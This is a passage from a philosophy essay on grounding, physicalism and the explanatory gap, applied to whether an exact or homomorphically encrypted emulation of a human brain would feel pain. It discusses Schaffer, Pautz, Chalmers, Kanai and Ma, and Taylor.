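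This leaves the nature of pain. Part of what it is to be red is that scarlet things are red, so perhaps part of what it is to be in pain is that people whose C-fibres are firing are in pain. But the conceivability of zombies is some evidence against this. Many philosophers also think that having an experience puts us in a position to know its whole nature. If they are right, this too counts against the proposal because, as Blaesi says, nobody who stubs a toe learns anything about C-fibres from the pain.

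Perhaps scientists could discover the nature of pain, as they discovered that two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, both count as jade. We could then say that being jade is being one of those minerals, or that it is having some property or other that plays a certain role. Either way, we would be defining jade in other terms. If we did the same for pain, we would have a reductive account of it, which ground physicalism was supposed to do without. So ground physicalists must either leave the gap open or lose one of the main attractions of their view.

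The philosopher Janet Levin, in a comment on the Blog of the APA, agrees that grounding can't close the gap but denies that identity does any better. Even if you looked at a scan of your own C-fibres while in pain, you could still wonder how that activity could be this feeling. By contrast, we can see why a certain molecular structure makes a glass fragile, because to be fragile is to be disposed to break when struck. We have no similar description of pain. Levin thinks that phenomenal concepts explain why both the identity claim and the grounding claim remain puzzling. Physicalists could then leave the gap open and choose between the two views for other reasons.

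In another comment on the Blog of the APA, Gene Witmer doubts that ground physicalists have any good reason to avoid a reductive account. Someone can agree that the nature of pain consists entirely in what it is like to feel it, and also hold that what it is like is a physical property. It may not seem physical, but if we trust that appearance, we should probably reject physicalism altogether.

Witmer also argues that we can discover something about a thing's nature without defining it in other terms. Suppose Amy buys Basil a meal, which makes him happy, and scientists discover that happiness is the firing of "h-fibres". It is then part of the nature of moral goodness that an act is to some extent good if it causes more h-fibre firing. We would have learned this partly from experience, without defining goodness in non-moral terms.

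This is a good counterexample to the claim that such discoveries always bring a reduction. But it combines a claim we could know without any neuroscience, that it is good to make people happy, with the neuroscientific claim that happiness is h-fibre firing. For pain, we would need something that we already knew to be sufficient for pain and that turned out to be a brain state. Witmer doesn't claim to have found such a thing, and there would probably be the same gap between the brain and anything that obviously sufficed for pain.

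Ground physicalists can also accept the first half of the dilemma. Schaffer thinks such gaps are everywhere, even between atoms and molecules, so one more doesn't worry him. Moran also defends the view in *Grounding physicalism and “Moorean” connections*, by appealing to laws of grounding that connect distinct kinds of property. They think the important question is whether a theory with such laws is still better than dualism.

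### Transparent explanations

In *Transparency and the Explanatory Gap*, a draft for Rabin's volume *Grounding and Consciousness*, Trogdon (2021) asks what is missing from physical explanations of pain. He calls an explanation *transparent* if it makes clear why the thing explained should be true, given what explains it. "My finger hurts because I touched the kettle" is a good causal explanation, but it isn't transparent, because one can still ask why touching hot things should hurt. Joseph Levine thinks physics explains the boiling point of water transparently, but that no physical explanation of how a brain state feels could be transparent.

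According to Chalmers and Jackson, an explanation is transparent if the explaining truths entail the explained truth a priori. The inferability requirement then implies that every full ground provides a transparent explanation. But Trogdon agrees with Schaffer that even the explanation of boiling doesn't meet this standard, since one can consistently suppose, as the zeroist does, that molecules have no effects and so never boil. If so, either Levine is wrong about water or transparency must be something other than a priori entailment.

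Rabin (2019) says that physics at least entails that everything is laid out *as if* there were molecules, meaning that there would be molecules if grounding permitted them. Trogdon finds this notion unclear. Suppose that in fact nothing composes anything. If we change the principles of grounding just enough to *permit* molecules, there may still be none. If we change them to *require* molecules, there will be some, but by the same test everything is also laid out as if there were pains, or anything else, because these too would exist if the principles required them.

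Trogdon also doubts Sassarini's proposal, which relies on ordinary claims about what exists rather than the claims of metaphysicians. The philosopher Trenton Merricks denies that there are any large non-living objects, and says his view is surprising because it contradicts what nearly everyone believes. If one can consistently reject even ordinary claims about such objects, those claims don't follow a priori from claims about atoms.

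On Trogdon's own account, we start with both truths, for example that the atoms behave in a certain way and that the water boils at a certain temperature, and ask whether we can conclude that the first grounds the second. We may use deduction and also *inference to the best explanation*, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the facts better than its rivals do. The inferences concern how the things and properties in the two facts are related. Trogdon thinks they succeed for water but not for pain.

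If he is right, water and pain differ in a way that doesn't depend on the inferability requirement. But an argument against physicalism would then need a new first premise, that full grounds always provide transparent explanations in his weaker sense. Ground physicalists have little reason to accept this, because they don't think grounding must leave traces we can recognise. They may also question whether the inferences fail for pain, since many of them think grounding best explains why pains and brain states always occur together.

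### Identity or grounding

In *How to Achieve the Physicalist Dream*, Pautz (2020) thinks that grounding physicalists give up the main advantage of physicalism. Chalmers says that physicists hope to find basic laws simple enough to print on a T-shirt. Dualists need additional laws for pains, smells, colours and every other kind of experience, and these are unlikely to fit on it. If pain is identical with a brain state, we don't need such laws, and we don't have to explain why the intensity of the pain rises with the firing rate, because they are the same thing.

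Pautz illustrates this with David Lewis's picture of a world made entirely of black and white pixels. Some of the pixels may form a face, and people with poor eyesight may see the face but not the pixels. But the face is nothing more than the arrangement of the pixels, and no law is needed to produce it. Identity physicalists think trees and pains are like the face.

Although Pautz thinks this is the best form of physicalism, he is inclined to reject it. One of his arguments is that if we start with red and move through colours by the smallest possible steps, we will never reach a sound, but a long series of small changes could turn the brain activity behind an experience of red into the activity behind an experience of a musical note. He concludes that the colour can't be the brain activity. An identity physicalist could reply that some of the patterns in between might be experiences that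 nobody has had, and that we can't rule these out by thinking about the colours we know. Pautz relies more on the observation that red doesn't seem to have any complex structure.

If we reject the identity, the ground physicalist needs a principle for each kind of experience. For pain, it might be:

- If the relevant part of someone's brain has firing rate R, this *grounds* the fact that they feel pain of intensity f(R).

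The dualist can copy it exactly, apart from one word:

- If the relevant part of someone's brain has firing rate R, this *causes* them, by a law of nature, to feel pain of intensity f(R).

In both cases, f is the same function from firing rates to intensities. Pautz argues that the two principles are equally complicated and fit the same observations equally well. So simplicity is not a reason to prefer grounding.

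Even if the ground physicalist's principle were a priori, and so satisfied the inferability requirement, the theory would be no simpler than dualism. Chalmers objected to Pautz that a priori principles, such as the principle that everything scarlet is red, never make a theory more complicated. Pautz replies that this one adds nothing because to be red just is to be scarlet, or crimson, or some other shade, so the principle is a matter of logic. A principle that links a firing rate to a distinct feeling goes beyond logic, however we come to know it, and so it does complicate the theory.

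Schaffer also replies that only fundamental things, not grounded ones, make a theory more complicated. Pautz tests this with a strange view on which someone who hallucinates a tomato is aware of a red, round, non-physical object. It would be odd if that object made the theory more complicated when the brain caused it by a law of nature, but not when the brain grounded it. Pautz also imagines a philosopher who says that the first state of the universe grounds every later state. If grounded things added no complexity, this view would count as extremely simple, even though it needs as many laws as ordinary physics.

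### Ground physicalism and dualism with laws

Ground physicalists and dualists can therefore agree that zombies are conceivable and that pain is distinct from any brain state. They can also agree about which brain states go with which pains. Schaffer lists several connected ways in which they still differ. Dualists hold that brain states and pains are separate and equally fundamental, and that the law of nature linking them could have been otherwise. Ground physicalists hold that only the physical side is fundamental, and that a principle of grounding links it to pain with metaphysical necessity.

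Schaffer also has an argument for preferring grounding. The basic laws of physics concern fundamental properties such as mass and charge, and describe how the whole universe develops over time. A law about C-fibre firing would be very different, since it would connect a complicated state of one animal with a feeling at the same moment. Physicists now generally reject John von Neumann's version of quantum mechanics, which gives measurements a special place in the basic laws, and Schaffer thinks giving neurons a special place is no better.

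Dualists could replace "C-fibre firing" with a list of all the arrangements of particles that count as C-fibre firing, but those arrangements may have little in common. Positing a separate law for each arrangement would require a vast number of laws. Dualists could instead propose that electrons have tiny pains. That law would concern fundamental things, but nothing about Nadia would follow from it without further principles for combining the pains of her particles. Grounding avoids these problems because it commonly links the higher levels of nature, for example when facts about someone's chemistry ground the fact that they are alive.

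Schaffer admits that ground physicalists have a T-shirt problem of their own. Pautz thinks they also lose most of the advantage Schaffer claims. A few general principles may be enough to get from particles to molecules and mountains, but we can't use them to work out which brain states are painful. Ground physicalists would still need special principles for experience that applied only to brains. Pautz agrees that basic laws about neurons would be unlike the rest of physics, but doesn't think this makes them impossible, since we can imagine a world with a basic law that anything sufficiently complex disappears.

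Schaffer seems to have a slight advantage here, because an unusual principle of grounding at least resembles other links between levels, unlike an unusual law of physics. But this advantage depends on his view that those other links also rest on basic principles. If facts about mountains follow from facts about particles without such principles, the principles for pain are as isolated as the dualist's laws.

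Observation could in theory help decide between them. Laws of nature may be probabilistic, so a brain state might produce pain only nine times out of ten, but philosophers usually think a full ground guarantees what it grounds. If identical brain states sometimes came with pain and sometimes didn't, we would have reason to prefer dualism. So far there is no evidence of this.

If grounded facts need not be inferable from their grounds, the difference between grounding pain and causing it depends on what grounding is. Pautz thinks the difference is real, because grounding and causing by law would be two distinct relations even if we can't define either. He adds that if grounding is part of the world, like the laws of nature, there is no reason we should always be able to discover it by reflection. Chalmers agrees that this would follow, but doubts that we have any such notion of grounding.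 If he is right, someone who gives up the inferability requirement also gives up the clearest way to distinguish a ground of pain from its cause.

### Grounding without physicalism

A non-physicalist can also believe that pain has a ground. Kit Fine allows for *natural* grounding, in which the physical facts ground experience with the necessity of a law of nature rather than metaphysical necessity. Blaesi counts this as a form of dualism. Other antiphysicalists hold that experiences have full metaphysical grounds, but that only some of these grounds are physical.

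For example, Nadia's pain might be grounded in the state of her brain together with a basic law that anyone whose brain is in such a state is in pain. Someone who knew both could infer the pain by simple logic, just as one can infer that a person ought to keep a promise from the facts and a moral principle. The inferability requirement would be true. Step 2 of the argument would also be true, because the physical truths leave out part of the ground. But the law is about pain. If pain is not fundamental and nothing grounds the law, the law violates Purity, the principle that no ungrounded fact is about anything non-fundamental.

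*Russellian monists* look for the missing part of the ground in the nature of matter. They point out that physics describes what charge does but not what it is in itself. Perhaps particles have a hidden nature, which might involve simple experiences, and someone who knew it could infer Nadia's pain. This would explain why step 2 seems true to us, since our physics leaves that nature out. If the hidden nature counts as physical, the view may be a form of physicalism, because a complete enough physics would then entail the pain.

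Nobody knows what such a nature would be like, so it is hard to say what a reasoner could infer from it. But the most familiar proposal, that particles have experiences, faces a problem that Schaffer takes from Goff. We can conceive of a creature that has all our particles, each with the same tiny experience it has in us, but that has no experience of its own. So even if the reasoner knew what it was like to be every electron in Nadia's brain, it might still be unable to tell that her finger hurts.

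## A brain emulated on a computer

Suppose engineers scan Nadia's brain just before she touches the kettle and write a program that copies it neuron by neuron. A computer runs the program together with a simulated body and kitchen. The simulated finger touches the simulated kettle, the emulated neurons fire just as Nadia's did, and a loudspeaker plays the word "ow". Does anything feel pain?

We will assume that the emulation is exact, which is already a lot to assume. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that computational functionalism rests on several claims that can be disputed separately, one of which is roughly that the brain does nothing a computer couldn't compute. Even if that is true, there are two links to check, one from the physical truths about the machine to the truths about which computation it runs, and one from those computational truths to what the machine feels,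 if it feels anything.

### A rock that runs every program

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If they are right, the rock on Nadia's windowsill is also running her emulation.

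Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through Putnam's proof. Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, because radiation from outside keeps changing it. Let s₁ cover all the states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ those in the second, and so on up to s₇. Now define two new states of the rock:

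a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, exactly as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same trick works for any automaton that takes no input.

Chalmers objects that running a program takes more than passing through the right sequence of states once. A calculator that shows 9 for 3 × 3 would also have shown 12 for 3 × 4. But if a lorry had shaken the house at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state that is neither a nor b. Most automata also have states that they don't enter on a particular run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those. Chalmers doesn't rely on the complaint that a and b are very unnatural states, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural ones.

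Chalmers then shows that Putnam's proof is easy to repair. Suppose the rock contains a clock (a part that ticks through a fixed sequence whatever happens around it) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it). Suppose also that the automaton has a third state, C, which it never enters on this run but which would lead to A. With the dial at 1, we count the odd ticks as A and the even ticks as B. With the dial at 2, we would count the first tick as C, the second as A, the third as B and so on. The dial never leaves 1, but it is true that if the rock had been in C, it would have gone to A. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore meets all the "what if" conditions for every automaton without input.

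So it isn't enough to add conditions about what would have happened. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) responds by requiring more structure. He describes automata whose states are long lists of values, with rules for how each value depends on the others. To run one, a physical system must have a separate region for each item on the list, and the regions must affect one another as the rules specify. For an automaton with a thousand items and ten possible values for each, Chalmers estimates that the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states has the right causal relations is less than one in N to the power N, where N is 10¹⁰⁰⁰. An emulation of Nadia's brain has billions of items, so we needn't worry that the rock runs it.

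Much here depends on the requirement of separate regions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a recent result that if we put no limits on how we translate between the states of a neural network and the states of an algorithm, every network implements every algorithm, even if we define implementation in terms of causes and interventions.

### Structure without labels

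In 2026 Alexander Lerchner revived the worry that what a system computes depends on who interprets it. He says the same changing voltage could represent Beethoven's Fifth or stock-market prices, and nothing about the voltage favours either reading. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, agree that nothing in the system favours one set of labels over another. But they argue that if experience depends on computation, it must depend on a structure the system has regardless of how anyone labels it.

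They propose two tests for such a structure. It must stay the same when we rename the system's states, and its parts must constrain one another in a way that shows up when someone interferes with them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) describes an electronic gate that illustrates the renaming test. The gate puts out 5 volts if both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It computes "and" if we read 5 volts as "true" and 0 volts as "false", but "or" if we swap those labels. So the pattern of voltages passes the test, but being an "and" gate fails it.

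Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, use a tiny machine to show what interference can reveal. It has two internal variables, x and y, which are each 0 or 1. At each step it receives an input u, also 0 or 1, and follows these rules:

new x = old y

new y = 1 if exactly one of old x and u is 1, and 0 otherwise

It shows the value of x. If both variables start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, it shows 0, 0, 1, 0. If an engineer holds y at 0 throughout, it shows only zeros.

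One could build this machine with two memory cells that it keeps overwriting. One could also "unfold" it into a chain with a new pair of components for every step, or store the right output for every possible series of inputs in a table. For any series of inputs up to the length of the chain, all three devices produce the same outputs. But holding y at 0 means fixing one memory cell in the first device and a whole row of components in the unfolded one, and nothing in the table corresponds to y. Kanai and Ma conclude that the devices have different internal structures, and that copying someone's behaviour might not copy what matters for experience.

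This is also their answer to the old objection that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Calling the emulation a simulation does not settle whether it has the same internal structure as Nadia's brain. Kanai and Ma prove that if experience depends only on that structure, and the emulation has it, then the emulation has the same experiences. They point out that the proof is almost immediate and that the real difficulty is whether the two conditions hold.

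Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, reply that observers are still involved, because the physical facts don't settle where a system ends, how to divide it into states or how to match those states to a computation. Ma and Kanai concede that someone has to choose the boundary and the variables, but they say this choice can be wrong. If we divide a machine up badly, it won't respond to interference as we predicted from our description. A label can't be wrong in this way, because calling the voltage "Beethoven" gives us no prediction to test.

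This is a good answer to Lerchner's example, but it doesn't single out one computation. Nadia's emulation, the operating system and the processor's basic instructions all run on the same machine at the same time. Kanai and Ma admit that several ways of dividing up a machine, at different scales, may pass their tests, and they leave open which scale matters for experience. Shagrir similarly argues against Chalmers that if one object can run several automata at once, and each is enough for a mind, the object might have several minds.

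### Inferring the computation from the physics

None of this is a problem for the inferability requirement. An ideal reasoner who knows the layout of the machine and the laws of physics can work out what each transistor does and what it would do in other circumstances. It can then check any way of dividing up the machine against Chalmers's definition, much as it can check a grid of cells for gliders. If there are infinitely many divisions to check, the reasoner must be able to take infinitely many steps. It ends up with a long list of all the computations the machine runs, including Nadia's emulation. Chalmers says we could tighten or loosen the definition for different purposes, so there may be borderline cases, but in those cases there would be no fact for the reasoner to miss.

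Suppose instead that Bishop and Nasuto are right that a machine runs a computation only relative to somebody's choices. The physical facts about the machine and those choices would then together make it true that the machine runs the emulation, and a reasoner who knew both could still infer that it does. Their objection is much worse for the idea that computation grounds experience. It would mean that whether the emulation was in pain depended on how somebody had decided to describe it, which is very hard to believe.

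### From the computation to the pain

Suppose the reasoner knows which computation the machine runs, down to each emulated neuron. The reasoner can infer that the loudspeaker will output "ow" and that the emulated Nadia will be careful with kettles from now on. Can the reasoner also infer that something feels pain?

Anyone who thinks that Nadia's pain can't be inferred from physics should also think that it can't be inferred from the computation that her brain and the machine both run. We have just seen how a reasoner could infer a computation from physics. If it could also infer pain from the computation, it could combine the two steps and infer Nadia's pain from physics.

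Computational functionalists say that the right computation is *enough* for experience, but this can mean two things. It may be that the computation fully grounds the experience, so that no possible world contains the one without the other. Or it may be that a law of nature ties them together, so that every such emulation has experiences in our world but might not have them under other laws. Kanai and Ma say explicitly that their result is compatible with both. What one can say about grounding depends on the inferability requirement and on whether there is a gap:

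| | There is a gap: no reasoner could infer the experience from the computation | There is no gap: an ideal reasoner could infer it |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept the requirement** | The computation doesn't fully ground the experience. A law of nature may still give every such emulation experience. | The computation can ground the experience, probably because experience has a functional analysis. |
| **Reject the requirement** | The computation may ground the experience, but so may something biological. | The computation can ground the experience. The inference is evidence that it does. |

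Someone who accepts both the requirement and the gap can still think that the emulation is in pain, as Chalmers does. He calls his view *nonreductive functionalism*, and holds that a basic law connects a system's organisation with its experience. The requirement and the gap together also don't support the view that only living brains can feel. If nobody can infer pain from facts about neurons, the requirement implies that those facts don't fully ground pain either.

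Someone who accepts the requirement and denies the gap is led to something like the view of Lewis and Armstrong, on which pain is whatever state plays a certain role. The emulation has a state that plays this role, or nearly does. But the role is usually described in terms of injuries and wincing, and the emulation has no skin to burn or face to wince. A functional analysis covers the emulation only if the analysis is abstract enough to count simulated injuries, or if the engineers connect the program to a robot. If the analysis requires flesh, the reasoner will infer that the emulation is not in pain.

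If we reject the requirement and accept the gap, the computation may ground the pain even if nobody could infer the pain from it. We would need a principle such as "in anything that runs this computation, running it grounds pain". But someone else can propose that only a certain state of living neurons grounds pain. Nadia satisfies both principles, and her emulation satisfies only the one about computation. Without the requirement, the gap doesn't count against either principle, but this doesn't help us choose between them.

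The last combination is less common but not odd. Someone might reject the requirement because of Schaffer's argument about molecules and still think that pain has a functional analysis.

The table leaves out people who think that experience is an illusion. On their view, there are no facts about what it is like to be Nadia for her brain or the computer to ground, so the requirement holds trivially here. We would still have to explain why Nadia and the emulation both insist that it hurts, but the reasoner can infer that from the computation. Chalmers finds the view unbelievable. He says he has "little idea what this could even mean", since we are surer of our experiences than of anything else. He also admits that he can't prove that he is conscious, and that arguments between the two camps tend to end with each side just insisting that it is right.

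### Fading qualia

The best-known argument that an emulation would have experiences is Chalmers's *fading qualia* argument. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) Chalmers imagines that he has a throbbing headache at a basketball game where the players wear bright red and yellow. Someone replaces his neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so he behaves the same throughout. If the all-silicon version at the end has no experience, his experience must have disappeared at some point during the replacement.

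His experience might have vanished all at once. Replacing a single neuron would then have switched off a whole field of vivid experience, and no basic law that we know of has such jumps. Or his experience might have faded. Halfway through, there would then have been someone, whom Chalmers calls Joe, who saw a tepid pink instead of bright red and felt only a slight twinge in the head. Joe would still say that the uniforms are dazzling and that his headache is terrible. He would be wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing, though he wouldn't be confused or distracted. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes that the experience neither vanishes nor fades, and that the silicon version has it too.

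Searle suggests that Joe might know what was going on, want to shout that he was going blind, and instead hear his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that something in Joe's head would have to correspond to this horrified thought, and nothing does, because the remaining neurons and the chips are all doing what they always did.

In another version, Chalmers imagines a silicon copy of one of his brain circuits installed next to the original, with a switch between them. Suppose the neurons produce an experience of red and the chips an experience of blue. As someone flips the switch back and forth, the apple on his desk looks red, then blue, then red again, but he notices nothing, because his brain is organised the same way in both positions. He finds these "dancing qualia" even harder to accept than Joe's case.

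To get from silicon chips to Nadia's emulation, Chalmers points out that a computer emulating a brain neuron by neuron has a memory location for each neuron. The voltages in these locations affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons do. We could get from the brain to the computer in small steps, and ask at each step whether the experience had faded.

Campero and colleagues report an objection from the philosopher Rosa Cao, who doubts that anyone could make the chips. A neuron responds to many different chemicals and constantly rebuilds its own connections, so perhaps only another neuron could do exactly what it does. Chalmers replies that he is only saying what such a system would experience *if* it existed. That is fair, but if Cao is right, we learn nothing about computers from the argument. The claim that rational people are generally right about their own experiences is also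 less secure than it looks, because all our evidence for it comes from people with ordinary brains, and Joe's is half silicon.

Even if the argument works, it supports at most a law of nature, as Chalmers says. Joe's story contains no contradiction, and Chalmers thinks only that nothing like it would happen in a world with our laws. The argument also starts from the fact that Chalmers is conscious, which he knows from his own experience. A reasoner who knew only the computational truths couldn't start there. At best, it could conclude that *if* one system with this organisation has certain experiences, so does any other system with that organisation.

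Someone who thinks that computation grounds experience can still use the argument. It counts against Joe no matter what ties experience to the brain, so it gives them a reason to prefer a principle about computation to one about living neurons. But a dualist can use it in the same way to choose between two laws.

### Which objections are about grounding

Campero and colleagues sort fourteen objections to digital consciousness by the level they concern, from a system's inputs and outputs down to its physical make-up, and by how much they would prove. Some would count only against computational functionalism, others would show that it is very hard to give a digital computer the right organisation, and the strongest would show that no digital computer could be conscious. We can also ask whether an objection threatens grounding or a law.

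Several of them threaten neither, because they are objections to our assumption that the emulation is exact. Roger Penrose argues that human insight goes beyond anything a computer can do. Others hold that the brain's processing is essentially analogue, or depends on a chaotic exchange with the body and its surroundings that a digital machine can only approximate. If so, the computer isn't running the right computation, and we learn nothing about what the right one would do.

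Others object that even the right computation isn't enough for experience. Some researchers think that experience depends on the brain's electromagnetic field. Supporters of integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how tightly a system's physical parts constrain one another, think that an ordinary computer scores very low whatever program it runs, because everything has to pass through components such as the central processor. If either group is right, there is no law that every such emulation has experience. The computation doesn't fully ground experience either, since full grounds necessitate what they ground.

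The reverse doesn't hold, because the Mary and zombie arguments target grounding and don't count against the law. Campero and colleagues leave both out of their fourteen arguments. They say that even if dualism is true, the right computation might still be enough for experience, by a law that connects the physical with the mental.

The triviality objection threatens both. If every rock ran Nadia's emulation, and a law made whatever ran it feel pain, every rock would feel pain. Chalmers's extra structure doesn't obviously answer another version of the objection. Which computation a system runs depends partly on what it *would* have done, but how Nadia feels presumably depends only on what actually happens in her. Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same series of states as a given program. If a robot feels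 something while it runs the program, and the states it never enters make no difference to what it feels, then a rock should feel it too.

Kanai and Ma answer that the only possibilities that count are those of parts that are active in the actual run, which excludes idle spare parts. The little machine reads and overwrites its memory cell for y at every step, and this same cell would have behaved differently if someone had interfered with it. This seems right as far as it goes. A glass is actually fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, and a working memory cell likewise actually has the power to respond differently. Both a ground and a law could involve such powers.

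Saad's *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (2024) finds the same split between grounding and laws among people who tie experience to biology. Some identify every experience with a biological state. Others say that biological states ground experiences, and dualists can say that biological states produce them by a law of nature. All three views imply that Nadia's emulation feels nothing. Saad thinks the urgent question about AI is what the laws of nature allow, and the answer doesn't depend on which of the three views is true. He suggests that we concentrate on a weaker claim, the *biological requirement*, that at least under our laws, whatever has an experience must have some biological state.

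If the biological requirement is true and a computer can run the whole emulation, then the emulation is not in pain, and its computation neither grounds pain nor produces it by law. But Saad also describes views on which experience depends only on a system's functional organisation and only a living brain can have that organisation. On those views, computation might ground experience even if the biological requirement is true, because nobody could build the emulation. If the biological requirement is false, computation may still not be enough. Experience might depend, for example, on how a creature is connected to the things it perceives, which is neither biology nor computation alone.

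### What evidence could decide

We can't settle any of this by asking the emulation. It says "ow" because of how the program works, and it would say it whether the computation grounded its pain, produced it through a law of nature, or came with no pain.

Experiments on people don't help much either. Neuroscientists might find a brain state that occurs exactly when people are in pain. But Saad points out that in people this state might also correlate perfectly with a functional state, which a machine could have without neurons. So a perfect correlation wouldn't even show whether it's the biology or the computation that matters, let alone whether the link is grounding or a law.

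Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, conclude that we can test a theory of consciousness only once we have fixed a way of inferring which systems are conscious. They design two circuits for a tollbooth that raises its barrier after eight quarters. Both use three bits of memory and behave identically, but only one has feedback between its parts. According to integrated information theory, the circuit with feedback is slightly conscious and the other is not conscious at all. If we infer experience from behaviour, the theory is refuted, because it treats two identically behaving machines differently. If we instead infer experience from the internal wiring on which the theory bases its predictions, nothing could refute it.

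Settling whether an emulated brain has experiences might help us choose between computational and biological theories, because they disagree about which systems have them. It can't help us decide whether physical facts ground experiences or a law links the two. A functionalist who believes in grounding and one who believes in a law can agree about what, if anything, each machine that anyone could build would feel.

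We also can't look for an identical state in the emulation that sometimes hurts and sometimes doesn't, though finding one in Nadia's brain would have counted against grounding. Two runs of the same program with the same inputs produce the same words, so a listener couldn't tell which run had hurt.

That leaves reasoning, but simplicity doesn't favour either side, for the reason Pautz gave about firing rates. Someone might still find a way to infer the pain from the computation, as one can infer a glider from the cells. There would then be no reason to believe in a separate law, since the computation alone would guarantee the pain.

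## An encrypted emulation

Suppose the engineers who emulated Nadia's brain run the program again in encrypted form. Everything in the computer's memory, including the emulated neurons, the simulated kettle and the final "ow", now looks like random digits. Anyone with the key could turn the digits back into an ordinary emulation, but the engineers have destroyed the only copy of the key. If the first emulation was in pain, it is hard to see how encryption could have removed the pain. The physical facts about the computer may then ground a pain that nobody could infer from them, even in billions of years.

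### Computing on encrypted bits

With ordinary encryption, one has to decrypt data before doing anything useful with it. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer work on the data while it stays encrypted. A toy version with the secret key 101 shows how this can work. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, we choose a small whole number r and any whole number q at random, and calculate:

c = m + 2r + 101q

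For example, with r = 3 and q = 7, the bit 1 becomes 1 + 6 + 707 = 714. With r = 2 and q = 5, the bit 0 becomes 0 + 4 + 505 = 509. To decrypt a number, we divide it by 101 and look at the remainder. The bit is 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even. Dividing 714 by 101 leaves 7, and dividing 509 by 101 leaves 4, so we get back 1 and 0.

Someone who doesn't know the key can still add or multiply the two encrypted numbers. The sum is 1,223, which leaves a remainder of 11 and decrypts to 1. Addition computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. The product is 363,426, which leaves 28 and decrypts to 0. Multiplication computes "and", which is 1 only when both bits are 1. Engineers can build any program from these two operations and the constant 1, so a computer could run a whole brain emulation by adding and multiplying large numbers that no one can interpret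 without the key. As *Representation biases* (2025) explains, decrypting the result of any step gives what the original computation would have contained at that step.

The toy scheme fails if the remainders grow too large. Multiplying three copies of 714 should give 1, since "1 and 1 and 1" is 1. But 7 × 7 × 7 is 343, which is more than 101, so the remainder is 40 and we get 0. Craig Gentry, who discovered the first scheme for unlimited computation in 2009, solved this by having the computer run decryption on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a new encryption of the same bit with a small remainder.

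The toy is also not secure, because its key is so short. A snooper could try every number up to a few hundred and keep the one that always leaves small remainders. Without the random 2r, even a longer key wouldn't help, because encryptions of 0 would be exact multiples of the key, as 707 and 505 would be in the toy, and Euclid's method for finding the largest common divisor would quickly reveal it. Serious versions use enormous numbers as well as random errors. They are too slow for many practical purposes, though a slow emulation would presumably feel just as much pain.

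### A key in another galaxy

In his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits the idea of an encrypted brain to his former student Andy Drucker. Drucker imagined running a simulation of your brain under homomorphic encryption, with the only key hidden in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer would seem to be shuffling gibberish. The question is whether it would be producing your consciousness.

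Aaronson explores a view on which an encrypted emulation might not be conscious. On this view, a conscious system must keep irreversibly amplifying microscopic fluctuations into large, lasting records. Those fluctuations wouldn't be encrypted, so they would leak information about what was happening inside the system. He says he has no convincing argument for the view and finds it attractive mainly because it would solve so many puzzles. The view also counts against ordinary emulations on digital computers being conscious, so it gives no special reason to think that encryption removes experience.

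Jessica Taylor's *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* turns the puzzle into an argument about physics and the mind. Leaving out some preliminaries, it goes as follows:

1. A digital computer can be conscious, for example by running a brain emulation.
2. If so, an encrypted emulation is conscious when the key is nearby.
3. Moving the key further away makes no difference.
4. Destroying the key makes no difference either.
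5. So there can be a conscious mind whose mental states nobody can efficiently infer from the physical facts.

Taylor assumes that each physical state of the universe comes with exactly one mental state, so the physical facts determine what the encrypted mind thinks. The only doubt is whether anyone could work out those thoughts efficiently. By "efficiently" she means in a number of steps that grows polynomially, on the most powerful computer physics allows, which is probably a quantum computer. She mainly discusses beliefs, such as Nadia's belief that she has burned her finger, and sets aside what it is like to see colours or feel pain.

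### Moving and destroying the key

To support step 2, Taylor compares encryption to a *virtual machine*, which is software that makes one computer behave like another. Several such layers already separate most programs from the chips that run them. She imagines a company that encrypts its emulated workers, decrypts only their finished work, which might include papers about consciousness, and claims that nobody experienced doing it. She thinks the company would be claiming to get something from nothing.

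Someone who denies that any computer is conscious has already rejected step 1. Those who accept step 1 because they think computation matters can use Chalmers's definition of running a program, on which separate parts of the machine must affect one another as the program specifies. In the toy scheme, each emulated bit has its own number somewhere in memory, and we count the number as 1 if dividing it by 101 leaves an odd remainder. If we replaced 714 with an encryption of 0, the rest of the run would go as if that bit had been 0. So the encrypted computer also runs Nadia's emulation, though we have to read its states in a less obvious way.

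This also makes steps 3 and 4 easier to accept. Chalmers's definition refers to the number 101, not to a piece of paper with "101" written on it. Burning the paper doesn't change how the numbers in memory affect each other.

Taylor has her own reasons for these steps. Suppose we move the key one centimetre at a time until it is a light-year away. If the experience stopped at some point, we could still wait for the computation to finish, bring the key back and decrypt the same results a conscious mind would have produced. If destroying the key a light-year away ended the experience, Nadia's pain would depend on a distant event that has no effect on her. Someone might also guess the key later, and it would be odd if this brought her experience back.

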